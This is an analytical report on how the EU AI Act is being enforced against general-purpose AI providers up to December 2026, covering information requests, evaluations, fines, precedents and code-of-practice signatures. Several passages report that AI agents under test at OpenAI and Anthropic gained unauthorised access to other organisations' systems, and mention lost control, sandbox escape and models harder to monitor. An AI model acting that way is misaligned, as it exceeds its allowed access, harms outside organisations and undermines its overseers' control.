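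The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

**Dialogue.** According to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office planned to continue its informal talks after August, if anything more intensively, and to use its formal powers only where talks were not enough. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may start before sending a request for information. The names are easy to confuse, but the two should be counted separately because, of the two, only an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI.

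**Alerts.** In July 2025 the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts until its own full powers began a year later, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But the panel first met shortly before August 2026, so it could have supplied few alerts, if any, in that year. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. This meeting should not be counted as an alert.

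Article 91 of the AI Act requires a request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or on a tip. Since August, employees have been able to report violations through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a general-purpose AI model have been able to file complaints about its provider.

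When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand much more access than an ordinary customer has. Its decision may cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must first check their independence, including any contracts with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

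Voluntary access should be recorded separately from Article 92 evaluations. Before August 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web. Neither was an Article 92 evaluation, because the Commission could not yet compel access.

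Opening formal proceedings is the first step toward a possible fine. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the company gave it misleading information. The rules set no deadline for finishing a case.

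**Measures.** Under the 2024 text of Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk, so RFIs alone are not enough. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

A case can skip steps. The Commission can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears at first sight to be an infringement. It could fine a company for ignoring an information request without evaluating its model. An observer should therefore record the date of each step a case reaches, and not assume that it has passed through all the earlier ones.

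### What makes an information request binding

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests for information (RFIs) were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call RFIs legally binding.

The Act has different rules for AI systems and for models. Companies can receive two kinds of information request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. The stricter kind is a request by formal decision.

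Article 91 provides for only one kind of information request for GPAI models. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also said before the powers began that these requests would become mandatory from August.

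Whether an RFI is binding therefore depends on its legal basis, whatever its title. A letter that cites Article 91 and asks about a model is binding even if it is headed "simple", but a simple request about a chatbot under Article 75 is not. The August letters asked model providers about their duties as model providers, so the letters were almost certainly binding.

A company that ignored an Article 91 information request could still argue that the title had misled it, and that its silence was neither intentional nor negligent. The argument is weak, but it has some support because Article 91 requires the letter to mention the fines for bad answers but not the fine for failing to answer. No court has ruled on the point. The Commission could most easily avoid the dispute by changing the title.

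### The record to early December 2026

Mätzler dates the first requests for information (RFIs) to 24 August and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests. The first RFIs therefore probably went out 22 days after the power to send them took effect, rather than 27.

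The letters required some developers of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later said that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The letters also covered copyright and missing training-data summaries.

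The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A developer may therefore have received no request because it was cooperative, and receiving one does not necessarily mean that a developer is under suspicion.

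The total number of letters is also uncertain. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients of the copyright letters alone, while Borak's figure seems to cover both subjects. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which suggests a common letter with a supplement, so adding the two groups together could count some companies twice.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are more targeted. During the summer, AI agents that the two companies were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

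| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say that they are in talks with both companies about the incidents |
| Between 1 and 14 October | The AI Office sends both companies RFIs |
| By 24 November | The Commission asks both companies for more information |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies |
| 4 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies; Bloomberg reports that it plans formal proceedings |

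Foo gives the July date in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bloomberg places the first approach in October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on the 14th. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. This is the order of steps in the Commission's FAQ, where formal powers follow when dialogue fails.

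The later questions, which Uuk summarises from the news site Rapporteur, covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed this on 9 October, so its advice may have shaped the questions, though this link appears in neither source.

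KultureGeek (2026), a French technology site, reports that each company received two requests for information, and it is the only source for the date of the replies. The evidence for the planned proceedings is even weaker, because Bloomberg relies on anonymous sources. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The count of formal proceedings is zero until the Commission opens one.

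### Measuring progress up the ladder

The basic indicator is the number of actions at each step. By 4 December, no source had reported a qualified alert, an Article 92 evaluation, formal proceedings or a required measure. Four other indicators show how many cases advance and how quickly.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Days from the start of a power to its first use | 22 for RFIs; 124 and counting for evaluations |
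| Response time | Days from an incident becoming public to the first RFI about it | 62 to 75 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Decision time | Days from a company's first reply to a higher step or a closure | 10 and counting (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Escalation rate | Cases that reached a higher step ÷ cases whose first reply is at least six months old | Not yet calculable |

The response time runs from 31 July, when both companies' incidents were already public, to an unknown day in the first half of October. If the August letters on security also went to OpenAI and Anthropic and covered the incidents, the response time would fall to 24 days. Keeping the list of recipients secret therefore makes the response time harder to measure.

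A follow-up letter should not pause or reset the count of decision time, because the AI Office could then keep the figure low by asking another question. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the count starts on 24 November, the only reported date for their replies. If either company answered its first letter earlier, its true figure is higher.

The escalation rate leaves out recent cases because they have had little time to progress. Suppose ten companies replied to information requests at least six months ago. The AI Office has since evaluated the models of two, announced that it closed the cases of four others, and said nothing about the remaining four. The escalation rate would be 20%, but 60% of the cases would have a known outcome. An observer should report both figures, because the escalation rate alone would make a regulator look weak if it quickly closed cases where the company was compliant.

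A case covers one company and one subject, so the two RFIs to Anthropic about its incidents belong to one case, and a later RFI about its copyright policy would start another. If ten or more companies receive essentially the same questions, the record should list them as one mass inquiry and give the number of recipients. The copyright letters are therefore one mass inquiry, and the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries are two targeted cases. The August safety letters cannot be classified until the number of recipients is known.

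### Why more requests may mean either strength or weakness

If the number of RFIs rises through 2027 and no case goes further, companies may be answering fully and fixing their problems, leaving the AI Office no reason to do more. Or the office may lack the staff, evidence or political support to act on what it learns.

The Act's limitation rules make the second possibility harder to spot. An RFI restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to ten years after the conduct ended. If a breach ended in August 2026, the Commission would have until August 2031 to impose a fine. One RFI in July 2031 would extend that to July 2036. An office that did not want to decide a case could therefore keep it open for years by sending occasional RFIs, each of which would add to the activity count.

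RFIs also depend on companies' own accounts. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Commission to follow its RFIs with its full range of powers, starting with evaluations, and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about, for example, computing power and test results. Their point about self-declaration is sound, though they campaign for strict enforcement. A company that wrongly believes its test environment is secure can answer an RFI honestly and still mislead the AI Office.

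How long replies to RFIs have waited without an outcome is more informative than the number of RFIs, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a year of rising RFIs without escalation had a 50% chance under weak enforcement and a 40% chance under strong enforcement. The ratio would be 1.25, which is very little evidence of weak enforcement. If most replies had also waited more than six months without any outcome, the chances of seeing both might be 45% and 15%. The ratio would then be 3, and an observer who began at even odds would put the chance of weak enforcement at 75%.

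Anyone can check whether the mass inquiry on copyright worked by seeing whether the companies later publish their training-data summaries. If most do, the letters worked and no further step was necessary. Outsiders cannot check security inside a laboratory this way, so the absence of an evaluation matters more in those cases.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act's rules on models apply to a model under test, which the Act does not make clear. The companies can argue that the rules do not apply, because the incidents happened during testing.

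Their argument rests on the definition of a GPAI model. Article 3(63), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, its developer has no duties for it under the GPAI rules and the AI Office has no power to evaluate it. Constantin reports that lawyers hold this view of the incidents. The wording supports this view, and a company facing a fine can reasonably ask a court to read an exemption as written.

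The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the development of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if nothing before release counted. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can happen before release. Bloomberg's sources make a similar argument, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities.

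The implementing regulation seems to give some further support to the view that the Commission can act before a model's release, since it allows interim measures that prevent a model from "being made available on the market". But the phrase could also refer to stopping further sales of a model already on the market, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it implements.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the exemption should not apply, because that model had already been released. If the model was unreleased but the company sold others in the EU, the Commission could argue that the incident exposed weaknesses in risk management that also covers the released models. The case for the exemption is strongest when the company has no models on the EU market.

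The broader reading seems more convincing for established providers because it gives effect to the word "development" in Article 55. But it is far from certain to win in court, because the exemption is part of the definition on which every other GPAI duty depends. The Commission would be asking judges to apply a duty to models that the definition appears to exclude.

A narrow answer would greatly reduce what the AI Office can enforce. The Office could not evaluate a model before release or act on a containment failure in testing. A company could also use its most capable model internally for months without any duty to assess the risk. In a hypothetical case where a developer used a model internally for six months and then sold it for twelve, the Act would not apply for the first third of the model's working life. That period could also be the riskiest, since developers know least about a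 model when it is new.

This would make the indicators misleading. Escalation rates might rise because the AI Office would stop opening cases about testing and keep only those within its reduced powers. If the Commission drops a case because the Act does not apply, the record should therefore give lack of jurisdiction as the reason, since the closure would show that the law covers less than its supporters thought, not that the office is reluctant to enforce it.

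Both companies have replied to the Commission, so neither seems to have used the exemption to refuse an answer. They could still contest the Commission's jurisdiction later if a fine is at stake. The first real test of the exemption would come if a company refused to answer an RFI about pre-release testing or challenged such an RFI in court.

### Actions under other laws

The Commission can also pursue AI companies under other laws, and a count of AI Act enforcement should exclude those actions. For example, on 2 December it sent four information requests under the Digital Services Act to app stores and other platforms about "nudification" apps. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission asked how the platforms keep illegal apps from users, including minors, and whether they had assessed risks such as gender-based violence. Because the requests came on the day of an AI Act ban, they could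 easily be miscounted as AI Act requests.

Designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine would likewise not be an AI Act action, since the designation and the duties it brings fall under the Digital Services Act. It would also add little to the AI Office's authority, because the office already supervises ChatGPT as a system built on OpenAI's own model.

These actions can complement the AI Act or replace it. One test is whether the AI Act would have let the Commission pursue the same company for the same conduct. It mostly would not have for the app stores, because they distribute other companies' apps and the ban is aimed at those who supply or use the systems. A request to an app store may also remove more illegal apps than a case against one developer, so here the other law complements the AI Act.

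If the Commission opened a Digital Services Act case over a model risk that Article 55 covers, while its AI Act inquiry into the same developer stayed at the request-for-information stage, the case would be a substitute for AI Act enforcement. The public might be just as well protected, but companies would learn to fear the Digital Services Act more than the AI Act. Such substitutions should have their own column, with the company, the conduct and the law used.

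### Warning signs

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main date is 24 May 2027, six months after the Commission received their replies. It is a warning sign if the Commission has neither taken a further step nor said that it has closed the inquiry by then. Bloomberg's account implies a gap of at most 68 days between the replies and proceedings, so six months leaves ample room for ordinary delay. Before recording the warning sign, an observer should ask the Commission whether the inquiry has ended, because the Commission needs a formal decision to close proceedings but not to end an inquiry that never went beyond requests for information.

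Opening the proceedings in January instead of December would not indicate weaker enforcement, since Bloomberg reported in advance that this might happen. If they did not open at all, the reason would matter, because the Commission may be unsure that the Act covers testing, or it may fear American retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. If the Commission published an explanation based on the research exemption, that would point to a limit in the law. Silence after a tariff threat would be more worrying, because it could mean that the Commission had given in to pressure.

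A third round of questions about the same incidents, with no evaluation or proceedings, would also be a warning sign of weak enforcement. By then the AI Office would have had two chances to find out from the companies what happened, and it would probably learn more from access to the models than from another letter.

Another sign of weak enforcement would be if the AI Office had carried out no Article 92 evaluations by 2 August 2027, a year after the power to do so took effect. This would be partly excusable if the office confirmed that it had tested the models through voluntary access as deep as it could have demanded, but not if it had relied entirely on documents.

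The most serious sign of weak enforcement would be a company that ignored an RFI without consequences. If the Commission confirmed that a company had missed its deadline, and three months later had neither obtained the answers nor opened proceedings, other companies would learn that they could treat binding requests as voluntary. Christoph expects the AI Office's choices in the first months of enforcement to shape how seriously providers take the code of practice, and those choices are likely to shape how seriously they take RFIs too.

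## Fines and corrective orders

The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission can take a model off the EU market. No report up to 4 December 2026 mentions a fine or a corrective order under the Act. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to a sanction, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). By then, the Commission had held its powers over providers of general-purpose AI for only four months. Under three older EU laws, the first large fine came 8 to 27 months after the rules took effect.

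### The ceilings

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €1.4 billion |
| Most other duties for AI systems, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |
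| Any breach by a GPAI provider, including bad answers to an RFI | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, and its amended text appears in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The maximum fine for models is in the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company can be fined up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer about a chatbot and up to 3% for one about the model behind it.

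Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, get the same relief except for banned practices. Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for breaking a transparency duty with its chatbot, but up to €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, for a breach as a model provider. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to impose one close to that maximum.

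For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also charge a company daily penalties until it obeys. The European Parliament and Council set the limit at 5% of average daily income or turnover, which is about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. Its penalties would reach €600 million after 219 days. Article 101 also mentions daily penalties for GPAI providers but does not grant the power to impose them. If a GPAI provider ignores an order, the Commission may have to open a second case and fine the provider again.

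### What determines the amount

Article 99 lists ten factors for authorities to consider when deciding on fines over AI systems. Most concern the harm (how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected) or the company's conduct (whether it acted intentionally, cooperated, reported its own breach and helped the people affected). The company's size and its profit from the breach also matter.

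Article 101 lists far fewer factors for setting fines on GPAI providers. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. It can fine a provider only if the breach was intentional or negligent. If a provider took every reasonable precaution and still broke a rule, the Commission could require it to fix the problem but not fine it.

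Authorities must also consider fines that a company has already received for the same breach, or for the same activity under another law. A German fine of €2 million, for example, might look lenient to an observer who doesn't know that France has already fined the company €10 million (both figures are invented). A record of fines should therefore include related penalties from other authorities.

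A GPAI provider has the right to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask for the case file to prepare its reply. Under the Commission's procedural rules, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the documents in full, while its own staff see versions without other companies' secrets. Disputes over what is secret can delay a case, and the provider can ask for more time to reply. An observer who records the date of the preliminary findings can at least tell whether a case was slow before or after them.

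The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission or the AI Office imposes. National courts hear appeals against national fines, and in some countries they also impose the fines. The Commission's five-year time limit for fining a GPAI provider pauses while a case is before the EU courts, so the Commission may still have time to impose a new fine if the first is annulled after a long appeal.

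### Measures of results

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Number of decisions that find a breach | 0 |
| Severity | Fine ÷ legal maximum for that company | No fines |
| Case length | Days from the opening of proceedings to the decision | No proceedings |
| Upheld share | Amount left after appeals ÷ amount announced, for the same fines | No fines |
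| Paid share | Amount received ÷ amount due after appeals | No fines |
| Orders | Number of orders to change, restrict or withdraw a product, each type counted separately | 0 |

The number of decisions can differ from the number of fines reported in the news. In July 2026, newspapers reported a single fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) shows that there were two decisions, with a €460 million fine over Google Search and a €430 million fine over its app store. Each fine had its own legal maximum, so dividing the total by one maximum would make the fines look about twice as severe.

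The upheld share matters because courts sometimes overturn very large fines. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over its AdSense advertising business, and the EU's General Court annulled the whole fine in 2024. In 2022 the same court cut a €4.34 billion fine over Google's Android system to €4.125 billion, an upheld share of 95%. Khaleej Times' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (2026) counts six EU competition fines on Google totalling €10.38 billion, but the six came to about €12.09 billion when first announced. The lower total matches the individual fines only if it leaves out the AdSense fine and uses the reduced Android fine, so the courts had removed about 14% of the original amount.

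A GPAI provider can pay a fine years after it is announced, because the Commission has five years to collect it once the decision is final, and longer if it gives the provider time to pay.

### Why an order can matter more than a fine

A fine is a single payment, but a corrective order can change what a company sells. In the earlier example, the €20 billion company would lose sales worth about twice the maximum fine if it were off the EU market for three months.

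When the Commission fined Google for two breaches of the Digital Markets Act, it also ordered the company to end them within 60 days or face further penalties (Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches*). The search decision covers nine services, from shopping results to a solitaire game, and PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* argues that its reasoning matters more than the fine. That is plausible, because the order limits how Google can promote its own services for as long as it runs a search engine in the EU. According to Khaleej Times, Google's president of global affairs complained about having to remove features such as instant hotel prices. The Commission also suggested that Google apply the same principles to its AI-generated summaries, which shows how one decision can affect newer products.

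The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require a GPAI provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The Commission must evaluate a model before ordering the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but the text does not explicitly require an evaluation before a withdrawal order. That order need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding such a severe measure.

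If a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing the model under a corrective order ends official distribution but does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. An observer should therefore record what the order required, its deadline, and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed that it complied.

### How long the first fines took

| Law and company | Rules took effect | Case opened | Fine | Days to opening | Days from opening to decision |
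|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: Google (France) | 25 May 2018 | 25 May 2018 | €50 million, 21 January 2019 | 0 | 241 |
| Digital Services Act: X | 25 August 2023 | 18 December 2023 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 115 | 718 |
| DMA: Apple and Meta | 7 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | €500 million and €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 18 | 394 |
| DMA: Google | 7 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | €460 million and €430 million, 23 July 2026 | 18 | 850 |

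Munch's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (2025) gives the date and amounts of the April 2025 fines. *EU fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million* (The Record, 2025) reports that they were the first under the DMA. For the GDPR case, the opening date is the day the French data protection authority received the first complaint. For the other two laws, the second column gives the day the duties began to apply to these companies.

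The GDPR case is probably a poor guide to the AI Act. The French authority had enforced data protection law for decades, and every member state had an authority that could have issued the first large fine. The Commission was also already familiar with much of the conduct in the DMA cases. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* that the Commission began an earlier case over Google's favouring of its own services in 2010 and fined the company in 2017. The new case still took 850 days. Part of the delay may have been political, though EU officials deny this.

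The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent, since the Commission had to interpret new duties on risk and prove breaches of them. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December 2026, about a year after it fined X, the Commission had also fined two online retailers, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). It had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases by then, so such findings should not be counted as future fines.

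If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 December 2026 and took as long as it did with Apple and Meta, it would decide in late January 2028. At the pace of the case against X, it would decide in mid-December 2028.

The result also depends on which step counts as the opening. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes a GDPR case in which Italy's data protection authority penalised the chatbot company Character.AI on 3 July 2026. The authority had started investigating in November 2024, at least 580 days earlier, but began formal sanction proceedings only 158 days before its decision. If the count starts at the formal opening, a regulator that investigates for a long time beforehand will appear fast. For the AI Act, an observer should therefore also record the days from the first request for information (RFI) to the decision.

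### How large the fines were

Under the DMA, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Based on the turnover in their accounts, Apple, Meta and Google were each fined between 1.2% and 1.4% of the maximum. The French fine on Google under the GDPR was also about 1.3% of the maximum. Three companies and two laws are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a first fine on a very large company will be a tiny fraction of the maximum.

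In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the decisions but called the fines low and doubted they would change how the companies behave. The example from the start shows why EDRi may be right. For the €20 billion company, 1.3% of the maximum fine is €7.8 million, while compliance would cost €30 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught and fined, the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile. With fines at this level, any deterrent would have to come from the accompanying order or from larger fines for repeat breaches.

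### Why zero fines mean little at first

Suppose a strong enforcer takes an average of 24 months to issue its first fine and a weak one takes 120. If a fine is equally likely in every month, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of no fine after *t* months is

*P(no fine) = e^(−t/m)*

where *m* is the average wait. After four months, this chance is 85% for the strong enforcer and 97% for the weak one. An observer who began at even odds would then put the chance of weak enforcement at

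*0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.85) = 53%*

Both averages are only illustrative, but the three older laws give some basis for improving the strong enforcer's figure. Their first large fines came 241, 412 and 833 days after the rules took effect, an average of 495 days, or about 16 months. The table shows the chance that enforcement is weak if no fine has followed, with the weak enforcer's average kept at 120 months throughout.

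| Months since August 2026 | Strong average 24 months (illustrative) | Strong average 16 months (three laws) | Strong average 27 months (Digital Services Act only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (December 2026) | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| 12 (August 2027) | 60% | 65% | 58% |
| 24 (August 2028) | 69% | 78% | 66% |
| 36 (August 2029) | 77% | 87% | 73% |

Whichever average one uses, a lack of fines by December 2026 barely changes the odds. It would become substantial evidence only if it lasted until 2028 or 2029.

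The early figures are probably still too high, because the model allows for a fine in the first week, while a regulator must first investigate, send its findings and wait for a reply. None of the three laws led to a large fine in its first seven months, so four months without one should barely change the odds.

The later figures are less certain. All three laws eventually led to fines, and leaving out laws that never did may make the strong enforcer look faster than it is. The 120 months for a weak enforcer is not based on any data. Using 60 months instead would lower the estimate for August 2029 in the illustrative case from 77% to 71%.

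### Are early penalties necessary?

Critics accuse the Commission of being too hesitant with online platforms. According to inSüdthüringen, the Commission responds that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it aims to improve services rather than impose fines on principle. Around the start of December 2026, the Commission closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes such as an easier way to report illegal content. The AI Office takes a similar approach in preferring dialogue.

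The critics make a strong argument that companies lose little by waiting if the AI Office only ever asks them to correct a breach. Suppose compliance costs €30 million and the office detects one breach in ten. A company that waits has an expected cost of €3 million, because it pays for compliance only if the office finds the breach. A few early fines would make waiting riskier for every other company.

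But a rushed fine can damage credibility. If a court annulled the first AI Act fine because the Commission had misread an untested duty, other providers could cite the ruling in their own defence. A correction may also protect people sooner than a penalty that takes two years, and the threat of a penalty can help bring about that correction. Google had already started testing changes to its search results when the Commission fined it, and the Commission then indicated that daily penalties were unlikely.

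Correction without a fine is reasonable when a company made an honest mistake and fixed it quickly, but not when it hid the breach or delayed on purpose. Dialogue works only if companies answer truthfully, so even a regulator that prefers dialogue needs to punish misleading answers. A misleading answer is also much easier to prove than a failure to reduce a systemic risk, because the Commission can compare the answer with the company's own documents. An early fine for a misleading answer would probably do more for the AI Office's credibility, at less legal risk, than a quick fine over a disputed safety duty.

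An observer can count a correction as a success if the change is specific, dated and checkable by someone outside the company, which rules out a statement that talks were "constructive".

### Warning signs

If most cases open for more than 850 days have ended in neither a decision nor binding commitments, that is a warning sign. The slowest fine in the table took that long. Proceedings opened on 31 December 2026 would reach 850 days on 29 April 2029. A single overdue case is weaker evidence, because some cases under the Digital Services Act have also run for years. A formal closure counts as an outcome, but the reason for it should be recorded.

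Two successive fines below 1% of the legal maximum for serious breaches by large companies would be a sign of weak enforcement. A breach is serious here if it was intentional, harmed people outside the company or obstructed an investigation. The threshold is low because the fines under the Digital Markets Act were only slightly above it. A single fine would also be a warning sign if it were smaller than the company's gain from the breach, as estimated in the published decision, because the company would have profited from breaking the law.

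A corrective order that a company ignores is more worrying than a small fine. This indicator is met if, 60 days after the order's deadline, the company has not complied and the authority has neither granted an extension nor taken any step towards a penalty.

If the Commission has imposed no fines, issued no orders and accepted no binding commitments by 2 August 2029, three years after its powers began, that will be a warning sign of weak enforcement. The absence of fines alone will not be, because a regulator can force the withdrawal of a dangerous model without fining anyone.

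## Code of practice signatures, withdrawals and required publications

Signing a code of practice is voluntary, whereas fines depend on the Commission. Most large US developers and France's Mistral have signed the code for general-purpose models. xAI has signed one of the code's three chapters, and Meta and the Chinese developers have signed none. Signing does not guarantee compliance: in early December 2026, independent auditors could not find any legally required training summaries from four of the signatories.

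### What a signature changes in law

The code's Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties that all GPAI providers have under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter covers the extra duties of systemic-risk providers under Article 55.

These duties apply to every provider, and signing the code is a recognised way to show compliance with them. According to its FAQ, the European Commission will focus its enforcement against companies that follow the code on whether they keep to it. A company outside the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out.

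Following the code does not guarantee compliance, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out. The AI Office did give signatories some early leniency by promising to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The advantage was smaller than William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested, because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. That article had warned of a two-tier system that would shield signatories for a year and leave other companies exposed.

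According to Mätzler, the first RFIs showed that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. The code therefore works as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

### Who has signed

| Date | Companies listed as full signatories |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 |

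The first figure is from Euronews, and the others are from successive versions of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 21 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission names xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

By raw count, the code lost a quarter of its signatories in the months before enforcement began. Eight were no longer listed (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing), and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission's page gives no reason. The eight may have withdrawn, which the code allows at any time, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not provide a general-purpose model. No major developer left, so the drop provides almost no evidence about enforcement.

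Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats, and it still had not signed in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. That month it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties would depend on whether it published the model's weights. That is true only if Muse Wonder is not a systemic-risk model, because the Act's open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

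No Chinese developer was on the list in April, August or September 2026. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received RFIs in August, and that some of them have since begun publishing training summaries.

### Better measures than the raw count

A list of 21 names gives a small start-up the same weight as Google. The coverage share instead counts only the companies whose models could do the most harm:

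*coverage share = systemic-risk providers that signed the Safety and Security chapter ÷ all systemic-risk providers*

The denominator should come from the Commission's list of systemic-risk models under Article 52. The table instead uses a working list of 11 developers with models at or near the frontier. This list is an assumption, because a developer belongs on it only if it has a model on the EU market that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

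| Developer | Safety and Security | Transparency and Copyright | Training summaries found by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes, but not for every model |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed | Yes |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Yes |
| Alibaba, Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | None |

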